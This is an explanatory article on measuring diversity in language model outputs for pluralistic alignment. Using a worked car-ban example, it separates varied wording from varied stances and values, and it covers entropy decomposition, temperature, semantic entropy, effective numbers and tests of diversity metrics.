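# Confusing varied wording with varied values in language model outputs

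## What is being confused: varied text and varied values

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Each piece is chosen partly by chance, so asking a model the same question a hundred times can produce a hundred different texts. People disagree about many of the questions they bring to these models, and a field of research called pluralistic alignment studies how one model could serve all of them. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap whose terms later work has adopted, defines a pluralistic system as one that can represent "a diverse set of human values and perspectives". Whether the variety of a model's text is evidence of that capability depends on whether the values expressed vary or only the wording.

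### Five layers of an answer

Suppose someone asks a model "Should a city ban cars from its centre?" five times and gets these answers:

- Yes. Exhaust fumes harm the people who live there.
- Absolutely! Imagine toddlers breathing easily all along the high street.
- On balance, the medical evidence on urban air quality favours prohibition.
- Our grandparents gave downtown over to traffic, and our lungs have paid for it ever since. Time to take it back.
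- I'd go for it: shops do better when customers stroll past the window.

Another model, asked twice, produces "Yes, the city should ban cars from its centre" and "No, the city should not ban cars from its centre". These two answers share eight of their eleven distinct words. The first and third answers in the list share only one of eighteen, "the". A score based on word overlap would therefore rate the five answers as far more varied than the two, even though only the two disagree with each other.

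| Layer | What can differ | In the car-ban answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Words and sentence forms | "Exhaust fumes" in one answer, "urban air quality" in another |
| Framing and tone | The angle and the mood | Toddlers on the high street; a grievance about grandparents; a dry weighing of evidence |
| Reasons given | The considerations offered in support | Clean air in four of the five, trade in the other |
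| Stance | The position taken: for, against, mixed or none | For in all five; one for and one against in the plain pair |
| Priorities among values | Which consideration wins when two conflict | Not visible: no answer weighs health against, say, the freedom to drive |

Surface diversity means variation in the top two layers. A value is a consideration, such as fairness, liberty or care, that someone treats as a reason for or against an option and gives some priority relative to others. A value profile is a set of these priorities that shapes a person's stances across many questions. Priorities are the hardest layer to observe, because they show only in answers that sacrifice one value for another.

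A text can have a varied vocabulary and still be repetitive in other ways. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compared the vocabulary of language models with that of human texts such as emails and social media posts. In all 72 comparisons, the model's vocabulary was more varied than that of the matching human texts, though the shortness of some human messages may account for part of the gap. The models still repeated themselves. Mistral Large, for example, ranked in the middle for vocabulary but heavily reused the same openings.

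### How a model produces varied text

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 as the opening word and "No" has 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01.

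Temperature adjusts the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" by the same arithmetic as those of "car" and "vehicle", so it acts on both stance and wording. How much each one changes depends on how lopsided the probabilities were to begin with. Xu and Zhang (2026) offer a rough comparison in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. For one model, they found that higher temperatures increased the share of distinct answers to open-ended questions. They also gave four models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on social and moral attitudes, and sampled fifteen answers per question. They scored the spread of the answers from 0 to 100 using entropy, which measures how evenly answers fall across the options. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed the score by between −1.0 and +3.5 points for three models and by +7.8 points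 for the fourth. Fifteen samples is not many, but a higher temperature can evidently vary a model's wording without adding much variety to the opinions it chooses.

More randomness can also produce text that expresses no view. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reproduces very high-entropy samples that consist of broken words, stray symbols and fragments of code. These samples would still score as highly varied on any count of distinct words.

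### The usual inference

People usually infer that a model with more varied output is more pluralistic. Xu and Zhang start from the premise that output diversity "underpins pluralism", and they score cultural pluralism by the entropy of a model's answers, though they list the use of this proxy among their limitations. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar model outputs are, presents models' inability to generate diverse outputs as a significant challenge for pluralistic alignment. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, even treat low word overlap between samples as a possible sign of one kind of pluralism.

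A model that took the same stance every time could not represent an evenly split city, so some variation is necessary in that case. But the variation has to be in stance, and it has to match what people actually think. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, notes that a wide spread of answers may reflect real disagreement among people, or uncertainty in the model that no group of people shares.

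### Three kinds of pluralism, three kinds of evidence

Sorensen and colleagues divide pluralism into three properties. A model can have one without the others, so each needs a separate test.

A model has **distributional pluralism**, relative to a named population, if over repeated sampling it gives each answer as often as that population does. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with a hypothetical city considering whether to expand car-free streets, where 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. To test a model, a researcher samples many answers, sorts them by stance and compares the shares with the population's. One common score, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

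A model that backs broad expansion every time scores 0.5, no matter how lively its prose is. A model that splits its answers evenly among the three options scores about 0.17, which is better. But an even split is the most varied set of stances possible with three options, and it misrepresents the residents, whose views are less varied. Wu and Bodhwani note that when a population mostly agrees, a narrow set of answers represents it more faithfully.

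In its most common use, **Overton pluralism** is a property of a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains the whole window, and a single response can qualify by combining all the answers in the window.

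Wu and Bodhwani express the test as two fractions. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people support. Suppose residents support three views, and an answer presents two of them, broad expansion and expansion with exemptions, plus a scheme that no resident wants. Its coverage and validity are both two thirds. A reworded view does not count as a new one, and Wu and Bodhwani want evaluators to remove such duplicates before counting. The test does not require samples to differ, since a model could return the same balanced answer word for word a hundred times and still cover every view.

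A model has **steerable pluralism** if users can direct it to answer faithfully from a given perspective, for instance by telling it to put access for people with limited mobility first. A changed answer is weak evidence of this, since the model may have swapped its default for a stereotype. Where the perspective belongs to a group with known opinions, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's before and after the instruction, then subtracting the second distance from the first. A positive result means the model's answers moved closer to the group's, rather than just changing.

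All three tests need something from outside the model: a survey, a list of views that people recognise as reasonable, or independent evidence of what a perspective implies. Scores of text variety mostly need only the text. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) list the two kinds of measure in separate tables in *Narrowing the Horizon*, a study of which climate solutions models bring up. They observe that scores based on word sequences often miss overlap between ideas. The two kinds of measure overlap in tests of whether answers contradict one another, which compare the answers' claims rather than their wording.

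### Stance and value can come apart

Sorting answers by stance sets aside differences in wording, but it does not sort them by values. Two residents may both favour the ban, one to protect children's lungs and the other to have a quieter street to trade on. Shopkeepers who both put local livelihoods first may still vote on opposite sides, because one expects a ban to bring in customers on foot and the other expects customers to drive to a retail park.

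The philosopher Charles Stevenson called disputes like the shopkeepers' disagreements in belief, and distinguished them from disagreements in attitude. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, he thought that ethical arguments usually involve both, and that people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict. *TruthSplit* (2026), a system for analysing arguments from several perspectives, makes finer distinctions. It separates conflicts between values and different rankings of shared values from disputes over definitions and from differing assumptions, which may be purely factual.

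Evidence from people shows that a shared stance can rest on different values. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants ranked the values that mattered to a concrete question and then wrote an answer. The researchers looked for pairs of people who gave nearly the same direct answer but ranked the values differently. In one pair, both supported holding media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the participant from Singapore stressed accuracy and verifiability, while the participant from China stressed social harm and public order. Because the researchers searched for such pairs, this example shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) describes a similar pattern among people who defend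 hunting, not all of whom accept control or pleasure as grounds for it.

Trevor Bench-Capon's *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives a formal reason to expect this. It models debates in which an argument's force depends on how the audience ranks the value the argument promotes. Different rankings can explain why reasonable people disagree, but Bench-Capon also proved that some arguments prevail under every ranking. In a debate settled by such arguments, everyone reaches the same conclusion, so the conclusion doesn't reveal anyone's priorities.

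Opposed stances sometimes reflect different values, but not always. *PAKT* (2024), a tool for analysing debates, found that the two camps in arguments over a hunting ban often appealed to the same values but interpreted them differently. Stance was still a good guide to one value, concern for the equality and protection of people and animals, which appeared in 71% of the arguments for a ban and only 9% of those against.

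The broadest test found less evidence of a link between differences in values and disagreement. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) estimated value profiles for some 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, then checked whether users who disagreed had less similar profiles than users who agreed. Of 100 tests, most favoured no link. Six gave evidence for one, five of them from the Black Lives Matter community, where profiles varied most. When the researchers instead used profiles that 26 people had reported about themselves, most results became inconclusive. Counting how often a person's comments touch on a value is a noisy way to measure priorities, so poor measurement may partly explain the weak result.

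Some evidence from language models, however, links stances to values. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that models which converged on who was to blame in a moral dispute also converged on the values they invoked. But the models named these values in their explanations, and each could have borrowed them from its opponent's explanations. Differing stances are therefore evidence of differing values, but not proof, and the evidence is stronger on some questions than on others.

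Attributing a whole value profile takes even more evidence. Yao and colleagues also gave their participants a standard questionnaire on general values and used the results to predict which of two values each person would rank higher in a concrete case. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also shifted with the topic. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction on law and social justice, but well below it on personal life choices. The researchers used a language model to match people's own value terms to the questionnaire's categories, which may have obscured the link between the questionnaire results and the rankings. Even so, one answer about cars would be a poor basis for inferring a person's or a model's general values.

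### Representing many people's values, and holding several

"Pluralism" also has an older meaning in philosophy, which can cause further confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes moral value pluralism, the view that there are many different moral values, from political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people's freedom to act on their values. A person can defend tolerance without believing that values are plural. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering models by values, moves from the moral doctrine to the three kinds of model pluralism in a single paragraph, as though one were the basis for the other.

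A language model might carefully weigh clean air against the freedom to drive and favor the ban every time, drawing on several values but representing only one side of the city. Another model might reproduce the residents' split exactly, even if each resident cared about only one thing. It is also unclear whether a model holds values the way a person does. Peter and colleagues cite an argument that models are better understood as a superposition of personas than as holders of fixed opinions.

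Pluralistic alignment is mainly about representation, so calling a model pluralistic is incomplete without specifying whom it represents. Wu and Bodhwani ask anyone who makes this claim to state whose preferences define success.

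## What output entropy can and cannot show

Researchers often score the variety of a model's answers by their entropy. Part of what this score can show about pluralism follows from arithmetic alone.

Entropy measures how uncertain the result of a random draw is. A result with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from 1,024 equally likely texts has 10 bits, and a draw with only one possible result has none.

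Output entropy is the entropy of a model's distribution over whole responses to a prompt, so two responses that differ only by a comma count as separate outcomes. A researcher finds the stance entropy by grouping the responses that take the same stance, adding up the probabilities in each group, and computing the entropy of the totals.

### Splitting output entropy into two parts

Let *Y* be a model's response and *V* its stance, and suppose that a fixed coding rule gives every response exactly one stance. The probability of a response is then the probability of its stance times the probability of that response among all those with the same stance. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and averaging over all responses gives

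*H*(*Y*) = *H*(*V*) + *H*(*Y*|*V*)

The first term on the right is the stance entropy. The second is the conditional entropy, which is the average entropy of the responses within each stance. It covers any difference between answers that take the same stance, such as wording, tone, framing and reasons.

For example, suppose a model supports the car ban half the time, using one of eight equally likely texts, and opposes it half the time, using one of two equally likely texts. Its stance entropy is 1 bit. The supporting texts have an entropy of 3 bits and the opposing texts 1 bit, for an average of 2 bits. Adding the stance entropy to this average gives an output entropy of 3 bits.

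Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, proves the general version of this rule and illustrates it with written French. Sending the symbol "à" means sending a letter and then an accent, and the average number of bits per symbol is the average for the letter plus the average for the accent. Here the stance corresponds to the letter and the rest of the response to the accent.

Neither term can be negative, so stance entropy can never exceed output entropy. A very low output entropy therefore shows that the model's stance rarely varies. If output entropy is 0.1 bits, at least about 98.7% of the answers must take the same stance, so the model cannot match an evenly divided city by repeated sampling. The model could still have Overton pluralism, which does not require answers to differ.

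A high output entropy implies nothing about stances, as three imaginary models show:

| Model | Equally likely responses | Output entropy | Stance entropy | Entropy within stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 essays, all for the ban | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| B | Two essays, one for and one against | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C | 1,024 essays, half for and half against | 10 bits | 1 bit | 9 bits |

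Model A is far more varied than Model B when measured by output entropy, but less varied when measured by stance entropy. Models A and C have the same output entropy, so that figure alone is not enough to tell the one-sided model from the evenly split one.

Stance accounts for a smaller share of output entropy as answers get longer. If there are four possible stances (for, against, mixed and none), stance entropy is at most 2 bits. A 300-word answer with 1 bit of uncertainty per word has 300 bits. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the probability of a text shrinks exponentially with its length, so longer sentences tend to add more entropy. A model's output entropy could therefore rise just because its answers got longer.

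Some researchers correct for this by dividing by the length of the text, but the result is no longer an upper bound on stance entropy. If Model B's two essays are each 500 tokens long, its output entropy is 0.002 bits per token, which looks like near-certainty even though the model is evenly split.

The limit also depends on the coding rule. If two readers label the same ambiguous essay differently, a model that always returns that essay will seem to take two stances, even though the variation comes from the readers.

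Output entropy is most useful for comparing models when answers with the same stance vary equally in wording across those models, because any difference in total entropy must then come from stance. Restricting answers to a fixed list of options meets this condition. In the multiple-choice survey that Xu and Zhang gave to models, each option had one wording, so the entropy of the answers was the stance entropy. In free-form essays, the wording of a given stance may vary more in one model than in another.

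### What temperature does to a stance

Raising the temperature increases output entropy and can increase stance entropy too. Suppose a model's stance on the car ban depends on one token, with probability 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No". The odds are 99 to 1, and a temperature of *T* raises them to the power 1/*T*.

| Temperature | Odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" | Stance entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
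| 1 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| 1.5 | About 21.4 to 1 | About 0.955 | 0.26 bits |
| 2 | About 9.9 to 1 | About 0.909 | 0.44 bits |

As the temperature rises, the split moves toward 50–50, whatever the city's residents think. If 70% of them favour the ban, the model would match them at a temperature of about 5.4, and at higher temperatures its answers would be more evenly split than their views. If 70% oppose the ban, no temperature will produce a match, because changing the temperature never makes the less likely of two tokens the more likely one.

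Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, found a similar problem with text in general. They compared a model's distribution with a target distribution and measured recall, the share of the target that the model covers. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified case, recall commonly rises with temperature at first, then falls below its starting level while entropy keeps rising. Most sequences of tokens break the rules of the language, and a high temperature makes these sequences more likely. Their target was natural language rather than a population's opinions, but in both cases added randomness does not steer a model toward the target.

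The calculation for a single token simplifies what happens in an essay, where many tokens can settle the stance. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of tokens more even, but it can make the split between stances less even, because several tokens may lead to the same stance. Suppose one opening word, with a probability of 0.4, always leads to an essay for the ban, and six others, with a probability of 0.1 each, always lead to an essay against it. At a temperature of 2, the first word's probability falls to 0.25, so the split goes from 40–60 to 25–75.

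Small chances also add up over a long text. An essay might start out in favour of the ban and have ten points at which it could turn against the ban for good, each with a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1. About 90% of such essays stay in favour at that temperature, but only about 38% do at a temperature of 2. The effect of temperature on stance therefore depends on the model and the question, and researchers have to measure it case by case.

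### Grouping answers by meaning and by stance

Research on factual errors offers a precedent for grouping responses before computing entropy. Kuhn and colleagues wanted to predict when a model's answers to factual questions would be wrong. Uncertainty is a useful warning sign, but a model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not uncertain about the capital of France. Their measure, semantic entropy, has three steps:

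1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

"Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn et al., 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Converted to bits, the entropy is 1.36 over the three texts and 0.47 over the two meanings. The 0.89-bit difference comes from the choice between two ways of saying Paris.

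Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each logically implies the other, given the question. They check each pair with a small language model trained to recognise implication. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the model was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared semantic entropy with ordinary entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy scored a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy and 50% for guessing. So for short factual answers, variation in wording hides useful information about variation in meaning.

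Grouping by meaning still leaves too many groups for a study of stances. Of the five answers about the car ban, one cites exhaust fumes and another cites trade. Neither implies the other, so they differ in meaning, yet both support the ban. If the five answers are equally likely and each has its own meaning, the semantic entropy is 2.32 bits, but the stance entropy is 0 because all five support the ban.

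Two answers with the same meaning take the same stance, so every meaning group fits inside one stance group. Semantic entropy is therefore an upper limit on stance entropy, and usually a tighter one than output entropy, but high semantic entropy does not prove that stances vary.

When responses are grouped by stance, two belong together if they take the same position on the question asked, whatever else they contain. This rule suits essays better than comparing their full meanings. Farquhar and colleagues note that long passages make many claims and may agree only in part. When they considered regenerating sentences in biographies, they found that one version might describe a person's family and the next the person's profession. They had to break each biography into separate claims and reconstruct a question for each. Someone coding stances can ignore most of an essay's claims, because they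 need only its position on one question.

The coder still has to decide where one stance ends and another begins. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, their method separated answers that gave 1 October 1998 from an answer that gave only the year, and so wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. The researchers concluded that grouping takes context and judgement. The coder faces a similar problem in deciding whether "ban cars" and "ban cars except for disabled drivers" are the same stance.

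Categories of positions need fixed boundaries. Grouping positions whenever they seem close enough could put a total ban in the same category as no ban, because a total ban is close to a ban with exemptions, which is close to a weekend ban, which is close to no ban at all.

High entropy also means different things in the two fields. Farquhar and colleagues use high semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the software's random seed. Stances can be arbitrary too. A model that answers every yes-or-no question at random, with equal probability, has the highest possible stance entropy on each one but no consistent priorities behind its answers.

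### From bits to an effective number of stances

The concepts ecologists use to quantify species diversity also apply to stances. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) describes three components. **Richness**, or variety, is the number of categories present. **Evenness**, or balance, is how equally the items fall into those categories. **Disparity** is how much the categories differ. A model that supports the ban 99 times and opposes it once has a richness of two but little evenness. A model that alternates between a total ban and a ban with exemptions has less disparity than one that alternates between a total ban and no ban.

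Richness alone can mislead because it ignores how common each category is. Leinster observes that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so in effect there is barely more than one species. The effective number accounts for this imbalance. It is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, and it equals 2 to the power *H* for an entropy of *H* bits. A 99–1 split between two stances has an effective number of 1.06, the 91–9 split at a temperature of 2 has 1.36, and an even split has exactly 2.

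Effective numbers are also easier to compare than bits. Leinster describes a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. The effective number falls by 90%, but entropy falls by only 17%. Likewise, when a model goes from 1,024 equally likely essays to 512, it loses half its essays, but its entropy only falls from ten bits to nine.

Because effective numbers multiply when entropies add, the effective number of responses is the effective number of stances times the weighted geometric mean of the effective numbers of responses within each stance. This gives 1 × 1,024 for Model A, 2 × 1 for Model B and 2 × 512 for Model C. Reporting the two factors separately avoids confusing varied wording with varied stances.

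Even the effective number of stances does not show whether a model matches a population. In Wu and Bodhwani's imaginary city, where opinion on car-free streets divides 50–30–20, the effective number is 2.80. A model that swapped the largest and smallest shares would also score 2.80, but half of its answers would express the least popular view. Its total variation distance from the residents would be 0.3, worse than the 0.17 of a model that splits its answers evenly among the three views.

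The basic effective number also leaves out disparity, or how different the categories are. Leinster notes that, by this measure, a forest of ten equally common larch species is as diverse as one with ten very different kinds of tree. A more general formula accounts for similarity between categories. For two equally common categories with a similarity of *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it gives 2/(1 + *z*). If a total ban and a ban with exemptions have a similarity of 0.5, a model that splits evenly between them has an effective number of 1.33 instead of 2. Someone has to choose the similarity value, and van Dam objects that any such measure depends on an ad hoc choice of how to measure similarity.

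### Diversity depends on the categories

The same five answers about the car ban have different effective numbers depending on what the researcher counts.

| Categories | How the five answers divide | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | One in each of five groups | 5 |
| Main reason | Four cite clean air, one cites trade | 1.65 |
| Stance | All five support the ban | 1 |

None of these figures is wrong. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes the same flexibility in biology, where one measure can count functional groups, taxonomic groups, lineages or genetic sequences, depending on which similarities the researcher supplies. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on measures of diversity, includes the axiom that merging two identical species should leave diversity unchanged, but the axiom doesn't specify which species are identical. An editor may count two phrasings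 of one argument as different, while someone studying political views would count them as the same.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Leinster gives the example of butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest and in the vegetation below it. The canopy is at least as diverse as the lower level if every species counts as completely distinct. With the same butterfly counts, but with species of the same genus treated as half similar, the lower level is more diverse by most versions of the measure, because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to a single genus.

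In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity in language models is meaningful only relative to a context, and that the people concerned should name the differences that matter to them. Rios-Sialer sampled about 200 love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then had other models score each story from 0 to 1 on several features. The average scores were 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse and 0.99 for a different-sex couple. Scoring the same stories by plot or setting might reveal much more variety.

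A sceptic could reply that choosing the categories is itself a value judgement, so measuring stances is no more objective than counting words. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) cite Sarkar, who studied diversity across several fields and argued that normative assumptions determine which measures are suitable. They also found 188 papers that quantify diversity, in which researchers rarely justified their choice of measure.

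The sceptic is right that the choice of categories involves values. In the divided city, a researcher who merges the residents who want broad expansion with those who want exemptions gets an 80–20 split and an effective number of 1.65 instead of 2.80. Merging them implies that exemptions are a minor detail, and a resident who can't walk far may disagree. Splitting categories can never lower entropy, so a developer who wanted a model to look varied could use finer ones.

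Counting words does not avoid the problem, though. Leinster points out that treating all species as completely distinct is also a choice, and an extreme one. For text, it means giving a reworded sentence the same weight as a reversed stance, which is hard to defend if the purpose is to learn whether a model represents people who disagree.

The purpose also limits which categories are reasonable. If a developer claims that a model represents the residents of a city, the categories should include the distinctions residents draw themselves, such as the options on a ballot. Once the categories are fixed, people with very different values can check how many answers fall into each.

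Some findings hold under many sets of categories. If all of a model's answers fall into one category under a fine coding, they will also fall into one category under any coarser coding that merges those categories. When a finding depends on the choice of categories, a researcher can publish the results for each set. For a model that matched the divided city exactly, the researcher would report both 2.80 and 1.65, so that readers could see how much of the variety depends on whether exemptions matter.

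## Tests of the scores used to measure diversity

Software can score the variety in a set of texts without anyone labeling the stance each text takes. To test what such a score measures, researchers collect some sets whose texts they know to be similar in content and others whose texts they know to be different, then check whether the score differs between the two kinds of set.

### How the scores work

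Four scores are common. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Score | Calculation | Sign of varied text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Different n-grams in a set of responses, divided by all the n-grams in it | High |
| Self-BLEU | Average share of a response's n-grams that also appear in the other responses | Low |
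| Compression ratio | Size of the responses as a plain file, divided by their size after compression | Low |
| Mean cosine distance | 1 minus the cosine similarity of two responses, averaged over all pairs | High |

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with a human one. Compression replaces repeated strings with short pointers to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more.

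Ignoring punctuation, the five answers in favour of the car ban contain 59 two-word sequences, of which 58 are different, giving a distinct n-gram score of 0.98. The plain "Yes" and "No" answers contain 17, of which 11 are different, giving a score of 0.65.

Distinct n-grams, Self-BLEU and compression ratio depend on matching strings. Cosine distance depends on an embedding model trained on large amounts of text to give related phrases similar vectors.

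### When the same content comes in different words

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran an early test that later studies build on. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times without changing its content. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a set of rephrasings included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

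The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to an online comment and completing a three-word opening. Other workers rated how diverse each set was, with ten ratings per set. For every score, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated the varied sets from the rephrasings, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Basis for sorting the sets | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
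|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Cosine distance between sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Counting n-grams was better than guessing, but it missed much of the diversity people noticed. Embeddings came closer to the human ratings and almost matched them on replies.

Tevet and Berant also generated responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct n-grams correlated more strongly with temperature (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 across the three tasks) than human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. They used GPT-2 and another model from that period, so this result is a weak guide to current models. Their test of the scores does not depend on those models because it used responses written by people.

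They also note that it is easy to vary form while keeping content fixed, but almost impossible to vary content without changing form. If so, responses that barely differ in wording cannot differ much in content, which supports the use of word-based scores. Stance is a partial exception, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse it. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model's reasons and examples are repetitive, but weaker evidence that it always takes the same side.

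Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve scores on newer models. The models wrote sets of four sentences using given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". The researchers replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others to reduce the variety of content. They also made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense or by shuffling words. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and the researchers measured how often each score agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. On a sample of 70 pairs, five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time.

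For sets from GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, while mean cosine distance agreed 77% of the time. Most of that gap came from nonsensical text. Self-BLEU agreed 73.5% of the time on well-formed sets and 28% on low-quality ones, compared with 72.3% and 81% for cosine distance. For the other two models, cosine distance led by about 3 and 8 points on well-formed text. The study therefore gives only a modest reason to prefer embeddings for fluent answers, but a strong reason to distrust word-based scores when text starts to become incoherent. Random shuffling raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 93% to 99.9%.

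Correct solutions to a mathematics problem are another useful test, because they all reach the same answer and differ only in how they get there. Among opinions, the most similar case is a set of essays that take the same stance for different reasons. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two people labelled each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them. A score based on two-word sequences and one based on embeddings both rated some same-approach pairs as far apart and some different-approach pairs as close together.

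The researchers traced these errors to two causes. The first was that solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. In the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped, and both scores did worse on problems with more overlap. The second was rewording. After small changes, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, solutions with the same approach lay farther apart than original solutions with different approaches.

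Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to sort solutions by approach on a larger scale, after finding that it matched the human labels 85% of the time. They tested five scores, including two designed for mathematics. The scores usually ranked sets with two approaches above sets with one, but were much worse at ranking three approaches above two, or four above three. Similarly, a score might distinguish a model that always gives one argument from a model that gives several, but be of little use for comparing two models that both give several.

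Essays about a car ban also share text, since nearly all will mention cars, streets and residents. Writers can also reword any argument. Both causes of error could therefore affect scores of opinion essays, although the effect may not be the same size as in mathematics.

### When opposed stances look alike

Embeddings recognise paraphrases better than n-gram counts do, but they are prone to scoring opposing views as similar. Developers mostly train and test embedding models on tasks such as search, where two texts on the same topic should have similar embeddings, so essays for and against a car ban may have similar embeddings too.

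Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) measured this problem in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They wanted to use embeddings in online deliberation, where people write opinions in their own words, so they needed texts to lie close together when the same person would endorse both. In one example, a participant wants something to be legal because religion has no place in politics. A second text keeps almost every word but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A third makes the participant's argument in new words. A standard embedding model gave the participant's statement a similarity of 0.87 with the reversed text and 0.82 with the text that agreed.

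The researchers built 875 such triplets by having GPT-4o rewrite real participants' statements. They also used real votes from 11 deliberation datasets to check whether each participant's own text was closer to a statement the participant had rated higher than to one rated lower. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

| Embedding model | Real votes | Rewritten triplets | Rewritten triplets after retraining |
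|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Two of the four standard models placed the reversed statement closer more than 90% of the time. Blair and colleagues explain the result by splitting cosine similarity into two parts. Suppose that some directions in the embedding space represent stance and values, and that the remaining directions represent topic, wording and style. Then

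similarity = (agreement in stance and values) + (agreement in topic, wording and style)

and both parts have equal weight. People who share a stance often share wording too, so in ordinary data the parts tend to rise together and similarity seems to track agreement. Participants approved of the fifth of statements closest to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth. In the rewritten triplets the two parts conflict, and topic, wording and style usually outweigh stance.

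The researchers proved that training on such conflicts favours giving less weight to topic, wording and style. They then retrained the models on synthetic triplets, and the last column shows the results. The gain on real votes was smaller, from 65.2% to 68.6% for the best model. When they used participants' votes to learn which embedding directions mattered for each topic, accuracy rose to 77.6% on real votes and 81.1% on the rewritten triplets, without changing the embedding model. Embeddings therefore contain information about stance, but plain cosine distance captures it poorly.

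The triplets are deliberately difficult, and most people who disagree do not copy each other's sentences. But a language model might come close to doing so by using the same essay template for opposite conclusions. Its answers could then split evenly between two sides and still have a low mean cosine distance, so a low score does not prove that a model takes only one side.

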